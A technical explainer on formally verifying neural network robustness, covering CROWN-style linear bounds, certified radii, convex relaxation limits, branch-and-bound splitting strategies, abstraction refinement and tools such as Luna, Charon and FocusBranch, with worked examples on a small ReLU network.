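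CROWN's usual choice of α can give a loose bound. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x is between −1 and 2, the first ReLU has inputs from −1 to 2, so CROWN gives it slope 1. The second has inputs from −2 to 1, so it gets slope 0. The lower bound is then x, which can be as low as −1, although |x| is never negative. On the larger interval from −2 to 2, both slopes are 1 and the lower bound is 0, which is exact. Shrinking the input set can therefore make the bound worse when the slopes are chosen by a fixed rule.

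The α-CROWN method treats the slopes as adjustable and improves them by projected gradient descent. In the example, the lower line for |x| is (α1 − α2)·x, and its lowest value is α2 − α1 when α1 is larger than α2. Lowering α1 and raising α2 increases this value, so one gradient step of 0.5 brings both slopes to 0.5 and raises the bound from −1 to 0. Falsification tools use the same algorithm to search for inputs with a low margin, while α-CROWN uses it to search for slopes that give a high lower bound. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop after any step.

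Changing the slopes doesn't help prove the small network's property, because the lower bound on the margin uses only the upper lines. But changing them from 1 to 0 reduces the upper bound from c + 2 to c. The best slopes for the two bounds generally differ, so LeCates and Wu's tool, Luna, optimises the slopes separately for each bound.

In a deeper network, the slopes also affect the ranges of the inner neurons. Optimising the slopes only for the final bound may loosen an inner range, which can make more ReLUs unstable and worsen the result in later steps. Luna prevents this by keeping the best inner ranges found so far. When a new range is worse, Luna uses the old one but still computes the gradient from the new one, so the slopes that produced it can still improve.

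### Certified radius

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN and used its bounds to compute a certified radius, a distance within which no input change can alter the label. This radius is a lower bound on the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

To find a certified radius by bisection, a tool starts with one radius at which the proof succeeds and a larger one at which it fails, then tries the midpoint. For the small network with c = 1.4, take the box of points whose coordinates are each within r of (0, 0). Both ReLU inputs lie between −2r and 2r, the upper line is z/2 + r, and the lowest margin is 1.4 − 3r. Starting from 0 and 1, the search goes as follows:

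| Radius tried | Lower bound on the margin | Result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 | unknown | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | proven | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.275 | proven | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | 0.0875 | proven | 0.4375 to 0.5 |
| 0.46875 | −0.00625 | unknown | 0.4375 to 0.46875 |

The search returns 0.4375, the largest radius it has proven safe. The proof failed at the upper end of the interval, but the property may still hold there. With more steps, the result would approach 1.4/3, or about 0.467. With boxes, the bound is 1.4 − 4r, so the certified radius is 0.35.

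The true distance is 0.7. If an attack finds the counterexample (0.71, 0), the distance must lie between about 0.467 and 0.71. A better attack can lower the upper end towards 0.7. More bisection can't raise the lower end above 0.467, because that limit comes from the linear bounds. Tighter bounds or splitting the box into smaller pieces could raise the lower end.

A sound bound may get better on a larger set, as in the |x| example, so the bisection can miss a larger radius that the method would have proven. The radius it returns is still valid because the method proved it directly.

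Linear bounds also work for other distances. For Euclidean distance, the allowed inputs form a disc, on which x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −1.414r and 1.414r. The ReLU sum is then at most x1 + 1.414r, which is at most 2.414r, so the certified radius is 0.58. The true Euclidean distance to the nearest counterexample is also 0.7.

### The limit of single-neuron relaxations

Zonotopes, CROWN and approximate star sets all replace each ReLU separately with a convex shape. The triangle is the smallest such shape given only the range of the ReLU's input. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) put earlier verifiers based on linear programming into one framework and computed the best bounds that any method in it could reach. These bounds were still loose in every case it considered.

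For example, in the small network with c = 2.5, each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5 at (1, 0). The relaxation bounds each output separately, so it allows both to be 1.5 at once, and better slopes can't exclude the resulting sum of 3.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this limit while still treating one neuron at a time. It takes the weighted sum before the ReLU into account, together with the range of each input to that sum, where the triangle uses only the range of the total. For the small network this allows

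ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2

Both inequalities hold because x1 is at most 1 and x2 lies between −1 and 1. Together they bound the ReLU sum by 2, which is exact and proves the property for c = 2.5 without splitting. Each ReLU is also at most 1 + x1, but adding those two inequalities gives a bound of 4, no better than boxes. Because the bound depends on which inequalities are used, the paper's algorithms choose them while computing it.

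Another approach, the multi-neuron relaxation, encloses several ReLUs in one shape. For the small network, the shape could include the constraint that the two outputs add up to at most 2. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that this approach is also limited, because no fixed convex relaxation is exact on every ReLU network, however much computation it uses. For any such relaxation, any input region of the kind the paper considers and any error size, some network has a bounding error larger than that size. Errors can be this large because multiplying a network's output by 10 also multiplies the error by 10.

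A complete verifier therefore needs something besides a convex relaxation, usually splitting. The 2024 paper also finds that branch and bound needs fewer subproblems in theory with multi-neuron relaxations, although the methods it surveyed all use single-neuron ones. Whether this saves time depends on how much longer each subproblem takes to solve.

Loose bounds matter less for networks that were trained using them. According to the 2019 paper, Gowal and colleagues trained networks using box bounds and, with careful tuning, reached the highest verified accuracy at the time. Such training produces weights for which even a simple method gives a useful answer, but it doesn't help someone who must verify an existing network.

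### Luna

Most tools that use α-CROWN run it through auto_LiRPA, a Python library. It computes the bounds in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in the 2024 and 2025 competitions. Luna is a C++ version that is easier to build into verifiers written in other languages. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, leaving out the five that Luna doesn't yet support.

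With 20 optimisation steps and no graphics processor, Luna's output ranges were narrower on average than auto_LiRPA's on five benchmarks, equal on four and slightly wider on two. The largest gain was about 10 percent, on a set of networks that approximate controllers, and the gain on ACAS Xu was just under 2 percent. Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 problems within five minutes, and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. With a graphics processor, both finished every problem, and Luna was faster on every benchmark.

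On small networks, much of Luna's speed advantage over auto_LiRPA comes from start-up time. Luna takes 0.53 seconds to start and auto_LiRPA takes about 4.8. This explains nearly all of the difference on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, where the average times without a graphics processor were 0.47 and 5.10 seconds. A verifier that computes thousands of bounds in one run starts the library only once, so using Luna would save much less time per bound. Larger networks give better evidence that Luna calculates faster. On the CIFAR-100 image networks with a graphics processor, Luna took 13 seconds and auto_LiRPA took 25.

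The comparison measured how wide the ranges were and whether the calculation finished, but not how many properties each tool proved. A range that is 2 percent narrower changes the verdict only if the lower bound was already close to 0. Both tools use floating-point arithmetic, so their bounds are sound only up to rounding errors.

### Writing rules for new layers

Each activation function needs its own rules for choosing the bounding lines. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, the right lines depend on the sign of the input. Above 0 the curve bends downwards, so a line joining its ends over the input range is a lower bound and a tangent is an upper bound. Below 0 the roles are reversed. If the input range includes 0, the joining line may cross the curve, and the tool has to search for a tangent on each side.

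A rule that is sound for one activation function may not be sound for another. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) show in *Abstract Neural Networks* that a method of merging neurons that is sound for ReLU can fail for leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to 0.

Gu and colleagues use language models to write the rules. The user specifies an activation function and an abstract domain, and the system goes through these steps:

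1. A language model proposes several rules in a small language designed for this purpose.
2. A checker looks for errors in syntax and types, and a second model tries to repair them.
3. A solver either proves that a rule is sound for every possible range or returns a counterexample.
4. If no rule is sound, the system measures how far each one is from being sound and gives the best of them back to the model, along with its counterexamples.

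One of their examples is HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and x/6 + 1/2 in between. For ranges that extend past both −3 and 3, one model generated the line joining the two ends of the graph as both the lower and upper bound. On the range from −4 to 4, that line is x/8 + 1/2. It is 0.875 at x = 3, where the function is 1, so the upper bound is too low by 0.125. The lower bound is too high by the same amount at x = −3. On this range, (x + 3)/7 is a sound lower bound and (x + 4)/7 is a sound upper bound.

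The measure in step 4 uses a sample of points, so it can guide the search, but the solver must establish that a rule is sound. Gu and colleagues prove that the search ends after a limited number of improvements, but the proof assumes that the model keeps finding rules that are better by a fixed amount, which isn't guaranteed. In practice, the system stops after a set number of attempts.

All four models tested produced a sound rule for HardSigmoid. GPT-5 did so without counterexamples, while Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed several rounds of feedback. For functions that already had handwritten rules, the new rules certified the same share of images as the handwritten ones. Results for other functions varied widely. On one small digit network with the ELU activation, the rules certified only 14 percent of the correctly classified images. The image changes were also small, and on CIFAR-10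 only one pixel could change.

The solver can't handle ELU, sigmoid or GELU, an activation common in language models, so Gu and colleagues checked the rules for those functions by hand. The GELU rule is based on the false claim that GELU always rises, so it uses the function's values at the two ends of a range as its lowest and highest values. GELU actually falls until about x = −0.75, where it reaches −0.17, and then rises. For the range from −2 to 1, the rule gives a lower bound of about −0.05, so a verifier that relied on it could wrongly certify that GELU stays above −0.1 on that range. The reported certification rates of 94 to 100 percent for GELU networks therefore aren't backed by valid proofs. A correct rule would use −0.17, rounded down, as the lower bound if the range includes the lowest point of the curve, and the smaller of the two end values otherwise. The larger end value is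 always a correct upper bound.

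## Splitting the problem when the bounds are inconclusive

When the lower bound on the margin is negative, either the network violates the property or the bound is too loose. Linear bounds give a formula that never exceeds the margin on the input set, so the input where the formula is lowest is a natural candidate for a counterexample. Running the network once on that input may settle the question.

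In the small network, (1, 0) is such an input. With c = 1.4 it is a real counterexample, so the tool can stop. With c = 2.5 it is spurious, because the bound there is −0.5 but the real margin is 0.5.

A spurious counterexample shows only that the property holds at that one input. Suppose the margin is |x| − 0.05 for x between −1 and 2. CROWN's usual slopes again replace |x| with x, so the lower bound is lowest at x = −1. The real margin there is 0.95, but the property still fails at x = 0, where the margin is −0.05. The tool therefore has to tighten its bounds before it can decide, usually by splitting the problem.

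### Branch and bound

Branch and bound keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the whole input set:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin.
2. If the bound is 0 or more, the subproblem is proven, so drop it.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on the input where the bound is lowest. If the margin is negative, stop and return that input.
4. If the counterexample is spurious, split the subproblem into two parts that together cover it, and add both to the list.
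5. Repeat until the list is empty. The property then holds.

The order in which a tool processes subproblems affects how soon it finds a violation, but to prove the property it has to resolve all of them.

One way to split is on the sign of an unstable ReLU's input. In each part the ReLU is linear and no longer needs an approximation. For the small network with c = 2.5, splitting first on x1 + x2 and then on x1 − x2 gives the following:

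| Subproblem | Linear lower bound | Lowest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 | split |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 | split |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 1.5 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.5 | proven |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 | proven |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 | proven |

The first split proves the half where x1 + x2 is negative but doesn't raise the bound on the other half. The lowest point in that half is (1, 1), where the real margin is again 0.5. The second split removes the last approximation.

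The other way is to halve the range of an input. Halving x1 also takes five subproblems:

| Range of x1 | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −0.5 | split |
| −1 to 0 | 1.167 | proven |
| 0 to 1 | −0.167 | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.7 | proven |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 | proven |

Both ReLUs stay unstable in all five subproblems, but their input ranges shrink. When x1 is between 0 and 1, for example, each ReLU's input runs from −1 to 2 instead of −2 to 2, which brings the upper line closer to the ReLU. The choice of input to split also matters. Halving x2 instead of x1 gives a bound of −0.167 on both halves, so both need another split and the proof takes seven subproblems.

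The two methods differ more when the property barely holds. With c = 2.01, splitting on signs still takes five subproblems because the bounds become exact, while halving x1 takes 17. With c = 2, where the lowest margin is exactly 0, halving x1 never finishes because the bound on the last interval, of width h, is 2h/(2 + h) below the true minimum. This gap shrinks with every split but never reaches 0.

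### When to split inputs and when to split neurons

Halving every input once produces 2^n boxes for n inputs, which is 32 for an ACAS Xu network and about 10^236 for a 784-pixel image. With few inputs, though, one cut narrows the ranges of all the neurons and can make many stable, whereas a sign split fixes one ReLU.

Splitting on signs doesn't depend on the number of inputs, and it always ends because a network has a finite number of ReLUs. However, n unstable ReLUs can still produce 2^n final cases. Sign splits also add conditions, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, that the tool must take into account when it computes bounds. Leaving out these conditions doesn't change the small network's bounds, but it generally changes those of larger networks. For smooth activation functions, a tool can split a neuron's input range at a value other than zero, but the function is still curved on each piece.

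ReluVal, an earlier tool by Wang and colleagues, splits the problem by halving input ranges. It works on ACAS Xu, but they report that on handwritten digits it always timed out once each pixel could change by 5 or more grey levels. The number of free parameters matters more than the number of pixels. When a specification allows only changes in brightness, they halve the range for all the pixels at once, even for a driving network with 30,000 inputs.

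Among current tools, PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, while CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time, according to the tool descriptions collected by Kaulen and colleagues.

### Choosing which neuron to split

A large network may have thousands of unstable ReLUs, and splitting the wrong one can double the number of subproblems without raising the bound. Neurify (Wang et al., 2018) computes the gradient of the output with respect to each unstable ReLU's input and splits the ReLU with the largest gradient first. It then gives a linear solver each of the two cases, along with the linear bounds and the condition for a violation. If no input satisfies the constraints in either case, the property holds. Otherwise, Neurify runs the network on the input the solver found and, if that input doesn't violate the property, splits another ReLU.

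Wang and colleagues tested splitting on a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, using 100 digit images. When each pixel could change by up to 5 grey levels, linear bounds alone left 58 images undecided, and splitting reduced that number to 12. At 10 levels, the number fell only from 100 to 90. At 25 levels, it fell from 100 to 45, probably because real counterexamples are easier to find when larger changes are allowed.

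A neuron with a large gradient strongly affects the output, but its approximation may not be loose. Later scores account for both effect and looseness. BaBSR, a standard one, uses numbers already available from the bound calculation to estimate how much each split would raise the bound. FSB, which takes more computation, tries a selection of splits and compares the results.

### Reading the spurious counterexample

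A spurious counterexample is a point where the bound is too low, and a tool can measure how much each ReLU's approximation contributes to the error there. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) turn this measurement into a score called the Directional Relaxation Gap, and their method, DRG-BaB, splits the neuron with the highest score.

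The tool first needs the point where the linear bound is lowest. For a box of inputs it can read this point directly from the formula, by setting each input with a negative coefficient to its highest value and every other input to its lowest. It then computes for each unstable ReLU

score = |A| · (upper line − ReLU), both evaluated at that point

where A is the ReLU's coefficient in the bound on the margin. The score is 0 if A is positive, because the bound then uses the ReLU's lower line, whose slope α-CROWN can adjust. The upper line depends only on the range of the ReLU's input, so the tool has to narrow that range to improve it.

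In the small network with c = 2.5, the formula 0.5 − x1 doesn't contain x2, so the rule sets x2 to −1 and gives the point (1, −1). The first ReLU's input there is 0, where the upper line is 1 and the ReLU's output is 0, so its score is 1. The second ReLU's input is 2, where the line and the output are both 2, so its score is 0. DRG-BaB therefore splits on the first ReLU's input, x1 + x2. The point (1, 0) also minimises the bound, but both scores there would be 0.5.

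Li, Song and Li give an example showing that the width of a neuron's range is a poor guide. Neuron A's input runs from −2 to 18 and neuron B's from −4 to 4, with equal coefficients. At the spurious counterexample, A's input is 8 and its gap is 1, while B's input is 0 and its gap is 2. A rule based on width would choose A, although B causes more of the error. But the example doesn't show that a tool needs the counterexample, because comparing the heights of the upper lines at 0, which are 1.8 for A and 2 for B, would also select B. The two methods would differ if the counterexample's inputs were 0 for A and 4 for B. The gaps would then be 1.8 and 0, so the score based on the counterexample would select A, while comparing the heights at 0 would still select B.

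The experiments compared DRG-BaB with BaBSR inside α,β-CROWN on four image benchmarks. The table gives mean numbers of branches, with medians in brackets, and mean times:

| Benchmark | BaBSR branches | DRG-BaB branches | BaBSR time | DRG-BaB time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 9.80 s | 7.07 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 40.66 s | 29.37 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 25.18 s | 30.90 s |
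| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0) | 996 (0) | 8.53 s | 9.64 s |

BaBSR needed at most one branch on at least half of the problems, so the drop in the mean from 1,699 to 8 comes from a few difficult ones. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB usually did slightly better but needed much larger trees on a few problems, which raised its mean. FSB had the lowest mean number of branches on all four benchmarks, though it took longer than DRG-BaB on the Deep network.

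Tests of individual components give only limited support to the idea that the counterexample's location is what helps. Measuring the gaps at the centre of the input box instead raised the mean on the Deep network only from 8 to 11. On the Wide network it raised the mean from 52,884 to 79,847, but BaBSR, which uses no counterexample, needed only 33,533. Two other choices mattered more on the Deep network. Replacing the bound's coefficients with the real network's gradients raised the mean to 310,939. Also counting errors from the lower lines raised it from 9 to 976 on the problems that both versions solved.

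### Refining a smaller, merged network

Splitting keeps the network and divides its inputs or neuron states. The alternative is to verify a smaller network whose output is always at least as bad as the original's, and to restore detail only when needed. This approach, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), is well established in software verification. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applies it to neural networks by merging neurons.

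In their convention the output must stay below a limit, so the smaller network may overstate the output but never understate it. Take two inputs a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(2a − b)

To merge the two ReLUs, the method keeps the larger weight on each incoming connection and adds the outgoing weights. The result is 2·ReLU(2a − b), which is never below y and has a maximum of 4. If the limit is 4.5, the merged network is enough to prove the property, with one ReLU instead of two. If the limit is 3.5, the merged network has a counterexample at (1, 0), where it outputs 4. The original network outputs 3 there, so the counterexample is spurious and the method separates the two ReLUs again.

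Taking the larger weight is safe only if the incoming values can't be negative. In the small network used elsewhere, merging the neurons for x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would give 2·ReLU(x1 + x2). At (1, −1) this is 0 but the original sum is 2, so the merged network could miss a violation. In deeper layers the incoming values are ReLU outputs, so they are never negative.

The method also depends on whether raising a neuron's value raises or lowers the final output. Many neurons do both through different connections, so the method first splits each neuron into up to four copies and gives each copy only connections with the same effect. An ACAS Xu network grows from 300 hidden neurons to as many as 1,200 before merging begins.

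When a counterexample is spurious, the method chooses which neuron to separate by multiplying the change that merging made to an incoming weight by the change it made to the neuron's value. Suppose three neurons have values 1, 4 and 2 at the counterexample, and their weights from the first input are also 1, 4 and 2. The merged neuron has value 4 and weight 4. The products are 3 × 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third, so the method separates the first. Since the method only restores neurons, it eventually returns to the original network if no smaller network is enough.

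Merging nodes made the ACAS Xu networks only modestly smaller. Elboher and colleagues report that the final networks averaged 268.8 nodes among the runs that finished, down from 310 in the originals. They had expected that stopping the merging once a sample input violated the property would help, but merging as far as possible and then refining was almost always faster.

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) adds a second operation, which replaces a neuron with a constant equal to its highest or lowest possible value. This loses less accuracy than merging when two neurons have very different weights. In one example, the original output is 5, merging gives 15 and the constant gives 7. Its tool, NARv, needs at most two copies of each neuron and was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the 2019 method. NARv reduced the running time of two complete verifiers, Marabou and Planet,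 by up to 86.3 and 78.0 percent respectively. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses merged networks to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Discarding the part already proven

Ordinary branch and bound uses only the lowest value of each linear bound, although the bound may already prove the property on part of the subproblem. With c = 2.5, the small network's first bound is 0.5 − x1, which is 0 or more wherever x1 is at most 0.5, so only the strip where x1 is between 0.5 and 1 remains to be checked.

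*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) cuts away such proven parts. After splitting a box, it applies the parent's linear bound to both halves. If it splits the range of x1 at 0, it can discard the left half at once and shrink the right half to the strip. The bound on the strip is 0.1, so the proof needs two bound calculations instead of five.

When the bound depends on several inputs, the unproven part has a slanted edge, so it isn't a box. For the bound 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, it is a triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.667, 1). Relaxed clipping replaces the triangle with the smallest box that contains it, with x1 between 0.667 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. Complete clipping uses the triangle itself to tighten the ranges of individual neurons. The lowest value of x1 + x2 is −2 on the original square, 0.667 on the clipped box and 1 on the triangle.

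Complete clipping finds the value 1 without a general linear solver. It adds the triangle's condition to the objective with a multiplier β of 0 or more, and minimises

x1 + x2 + β·(1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2)

over the square. For any β the result is a valid lower bound on x1 + x2 in the triangle. As β changes, this bound follows a line that bends only where an input's coefficient becomes 0, here at β = 2/3 and β = 2. The bounds at those values are 1/3 and 1, so the best one is 1. With a single condition this calculation is exact. With several, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time, and the result is valid but may not be the best possible. In one test a round took 0.0028 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for a similar accuracy.

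The same calculation works for sign splits. In a subproblem where a ReLU's input is assumed to be positive, the linear upper bound on that input must also be positive, which gives a condition on the network's inputs. Each further split adds another condition. Earlier tools usually computed the inner neurons' ranges once and reused them throughout the search, because recomputing them for each subproblem took too long.

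Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN and measured its effect on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the inputs. The lsnc benchmark is about the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys covers networks used in computer systems. "Relaxed" here includes the step that applies the parent's bound after the split.

| Benchmark | Subproblems: none / relaxed / complete | Seconds: none / relaxed / complete |
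|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 / 66.4 / 5.3 million | 115 / 98 / 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 / 2.6 / 1.5 million | 281 / 150 / 169 |
| nn4sys | 4.4 / 2.3 / 2.1 million | 1,581 / 1,166 / 2,846 |

On lsnc, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96 percent but the running time by only 27 percent, because each remaining subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, it nearly doubled the running time. Relaxed clipping is therefore the safer default, and complete clipping is worthwhile when the number of subproblems is the main obstacle. On the hardest of three control tasks, a simulated quadrotor, only complete clipping finished within the three-day limit, taking about 29 hours.

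Clipping also helped when the tool split ReLUs. On a benchmark of 100-class image networks, adding clipping to the tool's strongest earlier version raised the number of proven properties from 121 to 131. At most 168 of the benchmark's properties could hold.

### Splitting by which pixels change

Some specifications limit how many pixels can change but let each of those pixels take any value. If five pixels of a 784-pixel image can change, there are about 2.4 × 10^12 possible sets of five. Halving each pixel's range would not take advantage of the five-pixel limit, so *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem by where the changes are.

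The tool, FocusBranch, can still use linear bounds. It calculates how far each pixel could lower the bound and adds up the largest effects. Suppose the linear formula gives 5.5 for the original image, four pixels can lower it by 4, 3, 2 and 1, and at most two may change. The bound is then 5.5 − 4 − 3 = −1.5, which is inconclusive. If the pixel with effect 1 must be one of the two that change, the bound is 5.5 − 1 − 4 = 0.5, which rules out every pair containing that pixel. The tool also recomputes the inner neurons' ranges for each subproblem, which can raise the bound further.

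Each subproblem consists of a set of pixels and the minimum number of changes that must fall in that set. FocusBranch splits it in one of two ways:

- If the set is larger than that minimum, the tool covers it with smaller sets. For example, if at least two changes must fall among pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} are enough, because every pair lies in at least one of them.
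- If every pixel in the set must change, the tool adds one more pixel, with a separate subproblem for each choice.

FocusBranch first samples subproblems of different kinds to estimate how often it can prove them and how long each takes, then picks the plan with the lowest predicted time. If the bounds are still inconclusive once all the changed pixels are fixed, it uses mixed-integer programming to find a violation or prove there is none.

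Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 image classifiers, leaving out images with a known counterexample. It proved robustness in 2,799 of 3,189 cases with three to six changed pixels. With five changed pixels, it proved 641 of 740 cases within 30 minutes each, compared with 375 for the strongest earlier tool, CoVerD+top-t-GP, and 100 for the older CoVerD.

Part of this lead comes from faster computation. FocusBranch processes subproblems in batches, which CoVerD+top-t-GP can't do. On one digit network, FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 cases and CoVerD+top-t-GP proved 31. When Deng and colleagues made FocusBranch split the problem the way CoVerD+top-t-GP does, it still proved 56, so the new choice of splits accounts for only 5 of the 30 additional proofs on that network.

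## Searching for a counterexample and a proof together

When nobody knows whether a property holds, a tool has to look for both a counterexample and a proof, and each search can shorten the other. Bounds that prove the property on part of the input set leave less to search for violations. If running the real network on a single input gives a negative margin, the property is false and the tool can skip the remaining bounds.

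Both effects appear in the small network with c = 1.4. A gradient search that starts in the left triangle never moves, because the margin there is 1.4 everywhere. The linear bound on the whole square is inconclusive. If the tool splits the square at x1 = 0, the lower bound is 0.067 where x1 is negative and −1.267 where it is positive. The negative half, which contains the whole flat triangle, is therefore proven safe. From any starting point with x1 above 0, gradient descent with a step of 0.25 reaches a counterexample in at most three steps, and the tool can stop. Testing the point where the first linear bound is lowest would also have found a counterexample here, but in a larger network that point is often not a real counterexample.

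### Charon

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, built this combination into a tool called Charon. It treats each input region as follows:

1. Run PGD to find a point x* with a low margin. If the margin is 0 or less, return x* as a counterexample.
2. Choose an abstract domain and try to prove the property on the region.
3. If the proof fails, cut the region in two and start again on each part.

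Splitting the input region helps both searches. In a smaller region, PGD is less likely to get stuck far from a violation, and the abstract domain adds fewer unreachable outputs.

Charon also uses the result of a failed attack. A learned rule, which the paper calls a policy, uses four numbers to choose the domain and the cut: the margin at x*, the size of the gradient there, the distance from x* to the region's centre, and the region's average side length. A margin close to 0, for example, suggests that the proof will need a more precise domain. The policy can choose boxes or zonotopes, and it sets how many Charon may keep at once. With several zonotopes, Charon can enclose the two sides of a ReLU separately. The cut divides either the region's longest side or the side for the input that most influences the output, at a point between the region's centre and x*.

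The position of the cut can matter even in the small network. With c = 2.5, PGD ends on the right edge of the square, where x1 = 1. Cutting at x1 = 0.5, halfway between that edge and the centre, gives lower bounds of 0.357 on the left part and 0.1 on the right, so the proof takes three bounds instead of the five needed when halving the range of x1 each time.

Anderson and colleagues set the policy's parameters by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to predict which setting to try next. The training set was only 12 problems on an ACAS Xu network. They scored each setting by its total running time, counting any problem unsolved after 700 seconds as 1,400 seconds. They then used the resulting policy on image classifiers.

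### What delta-completeness guarantees

The procedure above may never finish, because PGD can keep missing a violation however small the regions become. Charon therefore stops when it finds a point whose margin is at most δ, a small positive number that the user chooses.

This change guarantees an answer. Suppose a region has been cut so small that the enclosure of its margin is narrower than δ. The enclosure contains the margin at x*, so if that margin is above δ, every value in the enclosure is above 0 and the region is proven. Otherwise Charon returns x*. The argument requires every cut to shrink both parts by at least a fixed factor. It also requires the enclosure to shrink in proportion to the region, which is true of boxes and zonotopes.

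Anderson and colleagues call the result δ-completeness. If Charon reports that a property is proven, the property holds. If it returns a point, the point violates the property or comes within δ of violating it. With δ = 0.01 and c = 2.005, the small network's lowest margin is 0.005, so the property holds, but Charon may still return (1, 0). Running the network on the returned point gives its margin. A negative margin is a violation, but a margin between 0 and δ doesn't settle whether the property holds. A smaller δ makes such inconclusive results rarer, but Charon may need more cuts.

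### Charon's results in 2019

The tests used 602 problems on seven image classifiers. In each problem, any pixel above a threshold could brighten to any value up to the maximum, and the other pixels stayed fixed. On the 585 problems for fully connected networks, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex, the solver Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017.

Much of this lead came from the attack. Charon found violations in 123 of the 585 problems, while Reluplex found one and ReluVal none. Charon also solved 59.7 percent more problems than AI2, an earlier abstract-domain tool, when AI2 could keep up to 64 zonotopes. AI2 can't report violations, so this comparison also favours Charon.

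The evidence for the learned policy is weaker. Where the property held, ReluVal solved 35 to 70 percent as many problems as Charon. But the tools also used different abstract domains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning. Testing Charon with a simple fixed policy would have measured that effect directly, but Anderson and colleagues didn't do this.

### The order of work in α,β-CROWN

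Like Charon, the verifier α,β-CROWN attacks first, but it uses linear bounds, whereas Charon chooses between boxes and zonotopes. According to Li and colleagues, for control problems it usually runs a PGD attack, then one bounding pass, and then branch and bound with further attacks on the subproblems. On the small network, the attack finds a violation when c = 1.4, the bounding pass proves the property when c = 3.5, and the tool has to split when c = 2.5.

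This order puts the quickest methods first. If the property holds, the attack finds nothing, but it usually takes little time compared with branch and bound. The bounding pass is useful even when inconclusive, because branch and bound can start from the ranges it computed for the inner neurons. Li and colleagues note that users can rearrange the stages.

Branch and bound handles only the problems that remain after PGD has found the easy violations and a single pass has proved the properties it can. A new branch-and-bound method may therefore look better in a test that skips the initial attack than it would in normal use.

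### Which subproblem to examine first

Processing subproblems in a good order can save most of the work if there is a violation, but a proof still requires resolving every subproblem. Graphics processors reduce the benefit of ordering. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once, and their order makes no difference while they all fit in one batch.

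The subproblems can be the different ways a property might fail. A robustness property for ten labels can fail in nine ways, one for each rival label. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, eager falsification, which Xingwu Guo and colleagues proposed in 2021. It measures the similarity between labels, called affinity, and first checks the rivals most similar to the label that should be preserved. For an image of a 4, it might check 9 before 0. If only one of the nine rivals can replace the label, checking in random order takes five checks on average to reach it, while a good measure of affinity might take one or two. If the property holds, the ordering saves no checks because the tool still has to rule out all nine rivals.

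Two methods from 2025 order the subproblems inside a branch-and-bound tree. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, introduced ABONN, and Zhang and colleagues followed it with Oliva. Both estimate how likely an unproven subproblem is to contain a counterexample with the formula

score = λ · depth / K + (1 − λ) · p / p_min

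Here depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the subproblem's lower bound on the margin, and p_min is the lowest such bound. A proven subproblem gets a score of −∞, and one with a confirmed counterexample gets +∞.

The first term favours deep subproblems, because a bound that is still negative after many splits is less likely to be negative only because of approximation. The second favours subproblems with very negative bounds. In one of Fukuda and colleagues' examples, the first split gives bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. Breadth-first search splits both subproblems, whereas ABONN goes straight to the one with −2.65 and finds a counterexample below it, which saves two bound calculations.

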